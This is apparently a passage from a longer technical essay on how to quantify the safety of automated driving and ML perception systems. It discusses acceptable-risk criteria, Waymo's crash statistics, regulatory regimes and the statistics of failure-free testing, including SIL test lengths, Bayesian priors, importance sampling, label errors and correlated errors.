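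For missed obstacles, the calculation again depends on the model's error rate. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method in the standard that, like the earlier formula for dangerous failures per hour, separates how often an obstacle appears from how likely the car is to miss it. Developers can then test the likelihood of a miss on its own, which takes much less driving, but judging the whole system was supposed to make this kind of miss rate unnecessary.

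### Where the acceptable rate comes from

The most common criterion for driverless cars is positive risk balance, which means causing less harm than human drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces it to a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm. A related French principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones.

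The minimum endogenous mortality criterion instead bases acceptable risk on natural deaths. Railway engineers traditionally take the lowest death rate of any age group, about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year for children between 5 and 15, and allow a new technical system to add at most a twentieth of that, 10⁻⁵ per person per year. According to Kläs and colleagues, the numerical targets in existing safety standards come from this criterion.

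Kläs and colleagues combine a numerical target with the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under this principle, developers have to keep making improvements until the cost is out of proportion to the benefit, but the principle itself sets no fixed rate.

Whether a harm rate is acceptable depends heavily on the criterion. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, or roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. If a driverless fleet replaced every car and was just as dangerous as human drivers, it would be at the limit of positive risk balance, but its death rate would be twelve times the limit for minimum endogenous mortality.

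Even a very low death rate can produce regular deaths in a large fleet. At 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, 10 million cars each driven 300 hours a year would cause about three deaths annually. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* (2025), a conference preview, announces a talk arguing that all the established criteria are inconsistent with the incident statistics of mature safety-critical car systems. The talk proposes "effectively no fleet incidents" as the reference.

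### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the largest record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes they had with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas.

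| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

(The crash counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals treat crashes as independent random events and the human rates as exact, so they cover only the chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.)

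There are still too few deaths to compare. Koopman and Widen's figure for the United States is about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, there would be fewer than four deaths in the distance that Waymo has driven. Waymo includes fatal crashes in the "serious injury or death" category but does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Crashes with serious injuries are also so rare that one more would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

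The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts all crashes that involve contact with its moving cars, whoever was at fault. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. It doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

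The percentage reductions depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, although Waymo's cars crash at similar rates in both cities. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities has much snow. Analysts also point out that the fleet drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

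Koopman and Widen warn that a new robotaxi may be safer than the average car only because it has better brakes and safety features, while its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. An insurance study covering 25.3 million of Waymo's miles largely addresses this concern. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving the latest generation of vehicles. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively.

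The overall result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, close to the present 82%. Waymo employees wrote many of the studies and the company helped with the insurance analysis, but anyone can check the crash counts against the reports Waymo files with the government. There is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people than average drivers do in these cities.

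The crash record does not give the cars a SIL. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the SIL 2 band. But a SIL limits dangerous failures, most of which may harm nobody, while the crash record includes collisions that other drivers caused. The record also depends on the lidar, the maps and the remote staff who advise the cars, so it does not measure the error rate of any model inside them. Another company using the same detector could have a much worse record.

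The method also requires a lot of exposure. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, but the tank's shutdown function receives only about one demand a year. The tank's operator could wait decades without learning whether the function meets its target.

### Harm that an average hides

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, considers positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, written in 2026, Koopman imagines that driverless cars replace all others and road deaths in the United States fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every remaining victim is a child on a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman expects that the public would reject these cars despite the lives saved.

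Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots". They may involve a type of mistake, a place or a group of people, as when the train detector misses only wheelchair users.

Crash rates leave out some incidents. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) cite 74 San Francisco Fire Department reports of robotaxis interfering with its work. Eleven of the incidents were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls. Nobody conclusively linked any of the 74 to an injury, but a blocked fire engine may arrive too late to help someone far from the robotaxi.

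Waymo's data show no sign that its cars have moved risk from passengers to people outside. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. They also had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The crash record is of little use for measuring the risk to smaller groups. Average human drivers would have had 93 injury crashes with pedestrians over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. If one injured pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, about 0.1 of those crashes would involve a wheelchair user. A fleet ten times as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers would probably have had one such crash or none, too few to distinguish from chance. Developers therefore have to test directly whether the cars detect wheelchair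 users, and the result will be a miss rate for that one group.

Koopman proposes replacing the single average with a list of minimum requirements, where doing very well on one could not make up for failing another. The requirements include causing no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, adding no substantial risk for any identifiable group, obeying the rules of the road, and having no defect serious enough for a recall. Koopman and Widen make the legal version of this argument. They point out that courts do not excuse a careless driver for having saved lives on other occasions, and they see no reason to treat a computer differently.

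Defenders of early deployment object that such demands delay a technology that already saves lives. The objection has some merit, because with enough groups and places to compare, any fleet will look worse than human drivers somewhere by chance. But Koopman does not ask for perfection on any requirement, and developers can fix the cause of many hot spots without taking the fleet off the road. SOTIF already requires some of this. As Putze and colleagues quote it, the remaining risk must meet the acceptance criteria and there must be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". The second condition would rule out the wheelchair fault once developers knew about it, but would not help them find it.

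### Harm before the evidence arrives

A company can build a crash record only by driving its cars among people who did not agree to take part in a test. Koopman and Widen note that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, when the test cars had driven far fewer miles than human drivers average per death. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore addresses how a company can decide, before deployment, whether its cars will be safer than human drivers.

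Companies usually respond by deploying in stages. They begin with a safety driver on board or with a few cars in an easy area, and expand as the evidence grows. Minor harm provides evidence first because it is more common. At the human rates in Waymo's comparison, average drivers would have about four injury crashes in the first million miles but only a 1 in 5 chance of a serious one. Companies would therefore find out fairly early if a fleet was much worse than human drivers, while relatively few people were exposed to it.

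The number of minor crashes does not reliably predict the number of deaths. In Waymo's record, serious crashes fell considerably more than injury crashes, and another design could show the opposite pattern. Koopman and Widen add that every car in a fleet has the same computer driver, so a faulty software update or a power cut that turns off traffic lights could cause many severe crashes at once. This risk would not show up in a long record of separate crashes, and part of that record may no longer apply after an update.

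Leading indicators are measurements that can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, such as how often the cars brake hard, run a red light, or meet a situation their developers assumed would not occur. These events accumulate much faster than injuries. Developers still have to show that a change in the indicator corresponds to a change in harm, and they can't show this for deaths until enough deaths have occurred to compare.

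Outside testers can also examine a system before it reaches the public. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, assessed Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Testers can use such results to reject a bad system without endangering anyone on public roads. Good results are much weaker evidence that a system will rarely kill, because that depends on situations the testers may not have thought to include.

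Before each release, Waymo prepares a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether the new version is ready, rather than relying on its crash record. It uses the record later to check that process. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

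Waymo also cites a RAND study that found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a good reason not to wait for perfection, but it applies only if the cars are already safer, which the company can't yet show from its record at the time of deployment.

### What regulators require

US regulators mostly look for specific defects. Koopman and Widen wrote in 2024 that manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and that no agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, but it has not usually considered a vehicle's overall harm rate. For example, it treated a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph as defective without asking whether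 the cars crashed less than others. Conversely, Koopman notes that a car with an unusually high crash rate can stay on the road if nobody can identify a particular defect.

NHTSA also requires operators of driverless cars to report their crashes, including every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo point out that the reports do not include miles driven. Outside researchers can therefore calculate a harm rate only for companies that choose to publish their mileage.

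European authorities approve vehicles before sale. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and German rules accept compliance with that standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment, according to Putze and colleagues. But they found that the standard's binding clauses never require developers to quantify the risk, so a carmaker could comply without stating a harm rate. The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, although manufacturers may use another measure.

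Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 refers to the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than Waymo's comparison with average drivers, who include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to calculate. Police reports may show how many crashes involved a drunk driver, but Waymo notes that there are no good local figures for how many miles people drive drunk, and without them nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober drivers.

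## How much testing a failure rate needs

Crash records, the sign detector's miss rate and the 4% assumed for each of the freight train's channels all come from counting failures, and a count can understate the true failure rate by chance. Engineers therefore ask for a confidence bound, a limit that the true rate lies below at a stated level of confidence. Demonstrating a lower limit takes a longer test. The test is often manageable at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 in continuous use it would take a single machine 34,000 years.

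### The zero-failure rule

In the simplest kind of test, nothing fails. If a component fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p once a component that bad would have had little chance of getting through:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

If p is small, showing with confidence C that a component fails on less than a fraction p of demands takes about ln(1 / (1 − C)) / p tests without a failure. That is about 3/p tests at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. For example, it takes 299 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a component fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, because a component that failed 1 time in 100 would pass all 299 slightly less than 5% of the time.

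*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) lists the conditions that IEC 61508 attaches to the rule for rarely used functions. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the demands in operation, the runs must be independent, every failure must be detected, and there must be more than 100 tests and no failures.

Records from ordinary use often don't meet the condition that failures are detected. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, points out that redundancy can hide failures and that people don't report failures without consequences. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the log may not record the failure.

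### Demands and hours for each SIL

The table applies the rule to the highest failure rate that each SIL allows, at 95% confidence.

| SIL | Demands without a failure | Hours without a failure | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figures. They wrote the paper to replace Annex D, the part of IEC 61508 that covers this calculation, because they found it sparse and sometimes misleading. Annex D requires ten times as much of everything, from 300 demands or 3 million hours at SIL 1 to 300,000 demands or 3 billion hours at SIL 4. It applies the rule to the lowest failure rate in each SIL band instead of the highest. (As Daniels and Tudor reproduce the annex, SIL 1 needs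 fewer hours at 99% confidence than at 95%, which must be a misprint.)

Braband and Schäbe use both conventions. Their 3 million hours for SIL 1 is the Annex D figure, but their 300 million hours for SIL 4 is the figure in the table above. This makes SIL 4 appear to take 100 times as long as SIL 1, when it takes 1,000 times as long under either convention.

Analog Devices suggests that Annex D's figures are stricter because the component under test is only part of a safety function and so should use only a tenth of the failure budget. When engineers have already divided the budget, they can apply the rule to the component's actual share. The shutdown function described earlier had a budget of 5 × 10⁻³, which takes 600 failure-free demands to demonstrate. The model's share of that budget was 1.0 × 10⁻³, which takes 3,000.

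The required confidence level affects the amount of testing less than the target failure rate does. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence when carmakers rely on a record of past use, which lowers the amount needed from 3/p to 1.2/p. For a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, that is 12 million hours instead of 30 million.

A company can add up the hours from its fleet, since every car runs the same model. If 10,000 cars each drive 300 hours a year, they reach the SIL 3 figure in ten years. At an average of 15 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles come to about 18 million hours. If no car had failed dangerously, that would be enough for SIL 2 but not for SIL 3. However, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the hours count only for the software version that ran them, so a company that updates its cars every few months would have to restart the count each time unless it could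 show that the old hours still applied.

### Tests that allow some failures

A trained model will usually miss something in a large test, and a version of the rule covers tests with failures. Testers count the failures and find the failure rate at which seeing so few would be unlikely. For example, the stop sign test from Kläs and colleagues allowed up to 148 misses in 100,000 images.

The developers could show the same miss rate of at most 0.2%, at 99.99% confidence, with only about 4,600 images if the component missed none of them. The larger test, with 100,000 images, is still the better choice for most components. A component that misses 0.1% of signs, half the permitted rate, has about a 1% chance of getting through 4,600 images without a miss. In the larger test, it would miss about 100 signs and almost certainly pass.

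For a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the trade-off looks like this:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing with half the permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 17 | 25,500 | 90% |

The zero-failure rule therefore gives the shortest test that could succeed, and a developer who plans for it needs a component whose failure rate is far below the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accounts for this when it sets the number of tests. It assumes that the true failure probability is about half the limit, and it caps the chances of rejecting that hypothesis when it is true and of accepting it when it is false.

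Developers have to fix the number of permitted failures in advance, and they can't keep testing versions until one passes. Suppose a team trains 14 versions of a detector, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, and gives each a fresh test at 95% confidence. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. Machine learning teams routinely train many versions and keep the best, so an assessor needs to know how many versions the team ran through the final test.

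### Failure rates that no test can show

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered one of the strictest targets, a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

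They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how quickly it improves as programmers find and fix faults. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

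Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In the test data for a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

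Developers who retrain a model after every serious miss go through the same cycle. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure.

Their best-known result concerns what to expect after a perfect test. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is

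t / (t + s)

A program that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running for that long again without failing. After 19,000 failure-free hours, an observer can be 95% sure that it will run for the next 1,000 without failing. Nobody can establish by testing alone that it will run for 10⁹ hours without failing.

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars in a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

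Waymo's cars had driven almost that distance by June 2026, so it no longer seems out of reach. However, that evidence came after deployment, and the software changed along the way. The published figures also don't list deaths separately or show whether the record would pass.

### A reactor protection system tested to 10⁻³

More modest targets are practical to test, such as the 10⁻³ failures per demand required of the protection system at Sizewell B, which shuts down the reactor when something goes wrong. At the 99% confidence the British regulator recommends, the rule requires about 4,600 tests. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, testers ran the final version through 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim that it met the target.

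The system suited this kind of test. Engineers could list the events that would require a shutdown, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure, and estimate how often each occurs. The system resets after every shutdown, so each test started from the same state and the testers didn't have to wait a year between demands. They could also easily tell whether the system had worked, because every simulated event was supposed to shut down the reactor. EDF Energy (2024) describes the same procedure for nuclear devices, with tests generated at random from a model of each device's expected use.

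Butler and Finelli had allowed for such cases. A flight control computer that handles ten inputs a second would take far too long to test, but if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate even the 10⁻⁹ target in about 16 days. They doubted that real systems would allow this, since a system that receives inputs less often usually takes longer to process each one, and testers also have to check each answer.

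An obstacle detector is somewhere between the two. It processes ten images a second, but an obstacle that requires emergency braking may appear only once in 100 hours. A computer could quickly run 3,000 recorded encounters through the model, but at that rate, recording them on the road would take 300,000 hours of driving, the same figure the table gives for SIL 1 in continuous use. Testing takes less time only if the encounters can be staged or simulated, as testers did at Sizewell B.

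Bishop and Povyakalo show how to combine separate tests of a system's parts when testers can't get the whole system together in one place. Suppose a function fails only if two different channels both fail, and each channel passes all 5,000 of its own tests. In the worst case, the channels fail on exactly the same demands, so each test of either channel counts as a test of the pair. That makes 10,000 tests, which gives a 99% bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the pair. This is half the bound for one channel, and it doesn't assume that the channels fail independently.

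### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian statistics lets assessors count other evidence towards the claim. Before the test, they express their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then update it with the results.

A neutral prior barely reduces the number of tests needed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses one that treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The estimated failure probability is then the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of tests plus two, so 1,000 tests without a failure give an estimate of about 1 in 1,000. This prior has exactly the same effect on a confidence bound as one extra failure-free test.

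A favourable prior can greatly reduce the testing needed, but the assessor has to justify it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody really knows. It therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only what they can defend and the method finds the prior that fits their statement but gives the least confidence in the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example of such a statement, in which an assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³.

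Suppose engineers want to claim with 95% confidence that a component fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and already have some confidence that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts all of that confidence at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the remaining probability just above 1 in 1,000. With this prior, the engineers need the following number of failure-free tests:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free tests needed |
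|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 94% | 210 |

Without any prior, the ordinary rule requires 3,000 tests, so engineers who start with 50% confidence gain nothing. Those who start with 90% save almost three quarters of the work, but their confidence must be in a failure rate well below the one they want to claim. If they were 90% confident only that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, the most pessimistic prior would put all the probability just above and just below that figure. Tests could not distinguish between the two, so further testing would add no confidence.

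The saving therefore depends on what justifies the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose method had succeeded on all n previous projects. Assuming no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, they put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1) / (n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But each success must be a similar component known to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, and showing that for each of the eight would take 30,000 failure-free demands. Few developers of trained models have such a record, and a new network design or new training data would raise doubts about whether the earlier components were similar enough.

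Later work uses the method to manage deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys cars in stages and uses the failure-free running so far to decide how much more risk it can take. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives partial weight to failure-free running in an earlier area of operation, whereas existing practice tends to count all or none of it. Someone has to choose the weight, and at one half, 2 million failure-free hours in the earlier area would count as 1 million.

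### Dividing up the inputs

Other methods try to get more out of each test by looking at where it falls among the possible inputs. Dong and colleagues (2023) proposed a reliability model that divides the inputs into small cells. It estimates how often each cell occurs in use and how often the model fails inside it, then multiplies the two and adds up the results:

failure probability = Σ (probability of the cell) × (failure rate within the cell)

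This is Pai's sum over the operational profile, with cells in place of single inputs. Dividing the inputs into cells does not by itself reduce the testing needed. If testers run 3,000 tests, spread over the cells in proportion to how often each occurs, and see no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 1 in 1,000, because all the remaining failures could be in one cell.

The saving comes from assuming that every input in a cell has the same correct answer. Testers can then take one labelled image, alter it slightly many times, and check whether the model's answer changes, without collecting or labelling anything new. This works well if the images the model gets wrong resemble altered versions of images the testers already have. Slightly altering an image of a person on foot won't produce an image of a person in a wheelchair, so a test set without wheelchair users would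 leave the cells for them empty. The estimated failure rate also depends on how often testers think each cell occurs. If the model always fails in a cell that testers believe occurs once in 10,000 images, but that occurs once in 1,000, the cell's contribution to the estimate will be a tenth of what it should be.

Peleska and colleagues mathematically analyse a network's layers to sort images into classes. They then use those classes in a statistical test that gives an error probability with an upper confidence limit. They argue that testers must use the network's internal structure to justify a claim of thorough test coverage.

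Knowing the classes helps testers notice gaps, but random testing still takes a long time to fill them. If a class occurs once in 10,000 images, testers need about 30,000 random images for a 95% chance of including it at least once, by the same calculation as the zero-failure rule. They can search for or create such images instead, but they then need a separate estimate of how often the class occurs in use. They also have to assume that the network performs similarly on all images in a class, so that a few can represent the rest.

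Goldman and Tsotsos are sceptical of measuring tests by how much of the network they activate. They cite experiments in which this coverage had no significant correlation with a model's performance. A test set that activates most of the network may also have the same gaps as the training data, because the network has only learned features in those data. The criticism applies less directly to Peleska and colleagues, who calculate an error probability as well as coverage, but their classes come from the same trained network.

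### Concentrating on rare events

In a simulator, testers can create dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose low sun shines into the camera in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and the model then misses 1 pedestrian in 100. If it misses nobody otherwise, its overall miss rate is 10⁻⁵, and random testing would find about one miss in 100,000 encounters. If testers instead set low sun in half of the simulator runs, they find a miss about every 200 runs. Low sun is then 500 times as common as in reality, so they count each miss as 1/500, which gives the same overall rate of 10⁻⁵.

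*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* similarly proposes re-enacting a rare encounter 1,000 times on a test track, with randomly varied conditions. Suppose the encounter happens once in 10,000 hours of driving and the car handles it safely every time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 per 1,000 encounters, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. It would take 10 million hours of ordinary driving to establish the same bound.

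The track test supports that figure only if the encounter happens as often as estimated and the staged version is as difficult as the real one. A simulator also has to reproduce the details that cause the model to fail, such as glare on a dirty lens. If simulated glare causes half as many misses as real glare, the estimated miss rate in glare will be half the true rate, however many runs the testers add.

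Testers must also know which situations to concentrate on. The low sun example assumed that the model misses nobody in other conditions. To show that those conditions together add less than 10⁻⁵ to the miss rate, testers would need about 300,000 random encounters without a miss. The method is therefore most useful for measuring known weaknesses, or for rejecting a model before years of road testing.

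### Wrong labels set a floor

Every calculation so far has assumed that the testers know the right answer. At Sizewell B they did, but the answers for camera images usually come from people who label them, and people make mistakes. Kläs and colleagues allow for this by adding the share of wrong labels to the result:

true miss rate ≤ upper bound from the test + share of wrong labels

Treating every wrong label as a hidden miss is cautious but defensible, because images that are hard for people to label also tend to be hard for the model. For example, a labeler and the model may both miss a small pedestrian in heavy rain.

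More images reduce the first term but not the second. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, no test can show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 by this formula, even if the model agrees with every label in a million images. Kläs and colleagues' target of 0.2% could still be met, but label errors would take up half of it. A target of 10⁻⁴ would require at most 1 wrong label in 10,000.

Testers can estimate the share of wrong labels by having several people label the same images and comparing their answers. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 label in 10,000 is wrong, they would have to recheck about 30,000 labels and find no mistakes. The people who recheck them would also have to be more reliable than the original labellers. Kläs and colleagues report that in most real projects, making labelling errors rare enough to ignore would cost far more than is reasonable.

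Rechecking only the images that the model appears to get wrong doesn't help much. It takes little work and removes false misses caused by bad labels, but the dangerous errors are among the images where the model and the label agree.

### Whether an image dataset can be large enough

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that developers will never have enough images. Developers usually gather images from the internet or from convenient places, so some images are much more likely to be included than others. If easy images are more likely to be included, the measured accuracy is too high, and adding more images collected the same way doesn't correct it. They cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of 10.

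They illustrate the problem with a formula in which the error of a non-random sample depends on the correlation between whether an image is in the dataset and whether the model gets it right. With a correlation of 0.1, a dataset containing half of all possible images would estimate the model's accuracy no better than 100 images chosen at random. They conclude that developers would need to collect 5 × 10¹⁹ images to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points if there were 10²⁰ possible images.

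That number is misleading because it assumes that the correlation stays at 0.1 for any dataset size. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves give a limit under which the correlation for a million images out of 10²⁰ can't exceed about 10⁻⁷. A million badly chosen images could still give a very wrong answer or a nearly right one, and the formula doesn't show which. Goldman and Tsotsos are right on the narrower point that a larger dataset doesn't remove bias in how developers chose the images, and that developers can't measure this bias from the dataset alone.

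The zero-failure rule has no term for the number of possible images, so 3,000 random tests support the same claim whether there are a million possible images or 10²⁰. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random samples work and give the example of a hospital that tests a model on every X-ray it takes in a year. If the next year's X-rays are similar, the result is a fair estimate for that hospital. A carmaker could come close to a random sample by recording every journey of a random selection of its customers' cars, although frames from the same journey would not count as independent tests.

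## Whether errors are independent enough to multiply

The freight train's rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour is far too low to demonstrate by testing. Gleirscher and colleagues got it by multiplying six miss rates of 4%. Similarly, Pai combined 12 images with a miss rate of 10% each and calculated that the sign detector would miss one sign in 20,000. Multiplying is valid only if the errors are independent, which means that a miss in one image or channel makes a miss in another no more likely. If errors tend to coincide, the true failure rate can be thousands of times higher than the calculated one.

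### Successive images of one sign

Pai's component misses a sign if it fails in at least 7 of 12 images, and its budget allows one missed sign in 5,000. If the network misses 10% of images, and always misses either all 12 images of a sign or none, the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget. If the misses always came in groups of seven instead, the same rate would average 1.2 misses per approach and the component would miss 17% of signs. To meet the budget whatever the pattern, the network could miss no more than about 1 image in 8,600, a limit roughly 1,000 times as strict as Pai's.

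The aircraft moves only about 1.6 metres between images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that a car's camera images are closely related if they are less than a metre apart and nearly unrelated after 10 metres. If the 10-metre distance also applies to the aircraft, the 19 metres available for detection contain about two independent views of six images each. If an error in one image always occurs in the other five images of the same view, the component would miss 1 sign in 100, which is still 50 times the budget.

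Pai defends the formula on the grounds that it only sets the requirements. This defence is sound, because the requirements limit missed signs as well as missed images. Pai also argues that the resulting requirements are the "tolerable worst-case", because random errors lie between perfect performance and consistent failure. This argument doesn't hold for the limit per image, since consistent failure is worse than random failure.

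Suppose the sun is low behind the sign on 1 approach in 1,000, and the network then misses the sign in all 12 images. On every other approach, it misses the sign in 9% of images, independently. Its overall miss rate per image is 9.1%, which meets the limit of 10%, but it misses about 1 sign in 1,000, five times the budget of 1 in 5,000. About 26 of the 26,393 independent images in Pai's test would show low sun, and they would be hard to notice among some 2,400 misses. A test on whole approaches would find the fault, but showing at 95% confidence that a network meets the budget takes 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign.

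*The missing link* (2021), a safety case for perception in automated driving, uses a "linking expression" to relate errors in single images to dangerous sequences of errors. For example, a car that repeatedly miscalculates the position of an oncoming vehicle may also get that vehicle's speed wrong and turn left in front of it. The linking expression can differ between conditions, because conditions affect how errors combine. Pai's binomial formula is also a linking expression, but it stays the same across conditions such as low sun and overcast skies.

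### Test images that repeat one another

Related images also make a test set less informative. The usual measure is the correlation ρ between errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If a test set has n images, with m from each approach, it is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. Suppose developers collect Pai's 26,393 images by taking 12 from each of about 2,200 approaches, and the correlation within an approach is 0.6. The set is then worth only about 3,500 independent images. By the inequality Pai uses, the possible sampling error grows from 1.2 percentage points to about 3.3. That is more than the whole gap between the 10% allowed in testing and the 12.4% allowed in use.

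### Inputs that are hard for every channel

Independence seems more plausible for parallel channels, which can have separate hardware and separate developers. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separate development is not enough. In their model, each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on x. The probability that one program fails is the average of θ over all inputs. The probability that two programs fail on the same input is the average of θ²:

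P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

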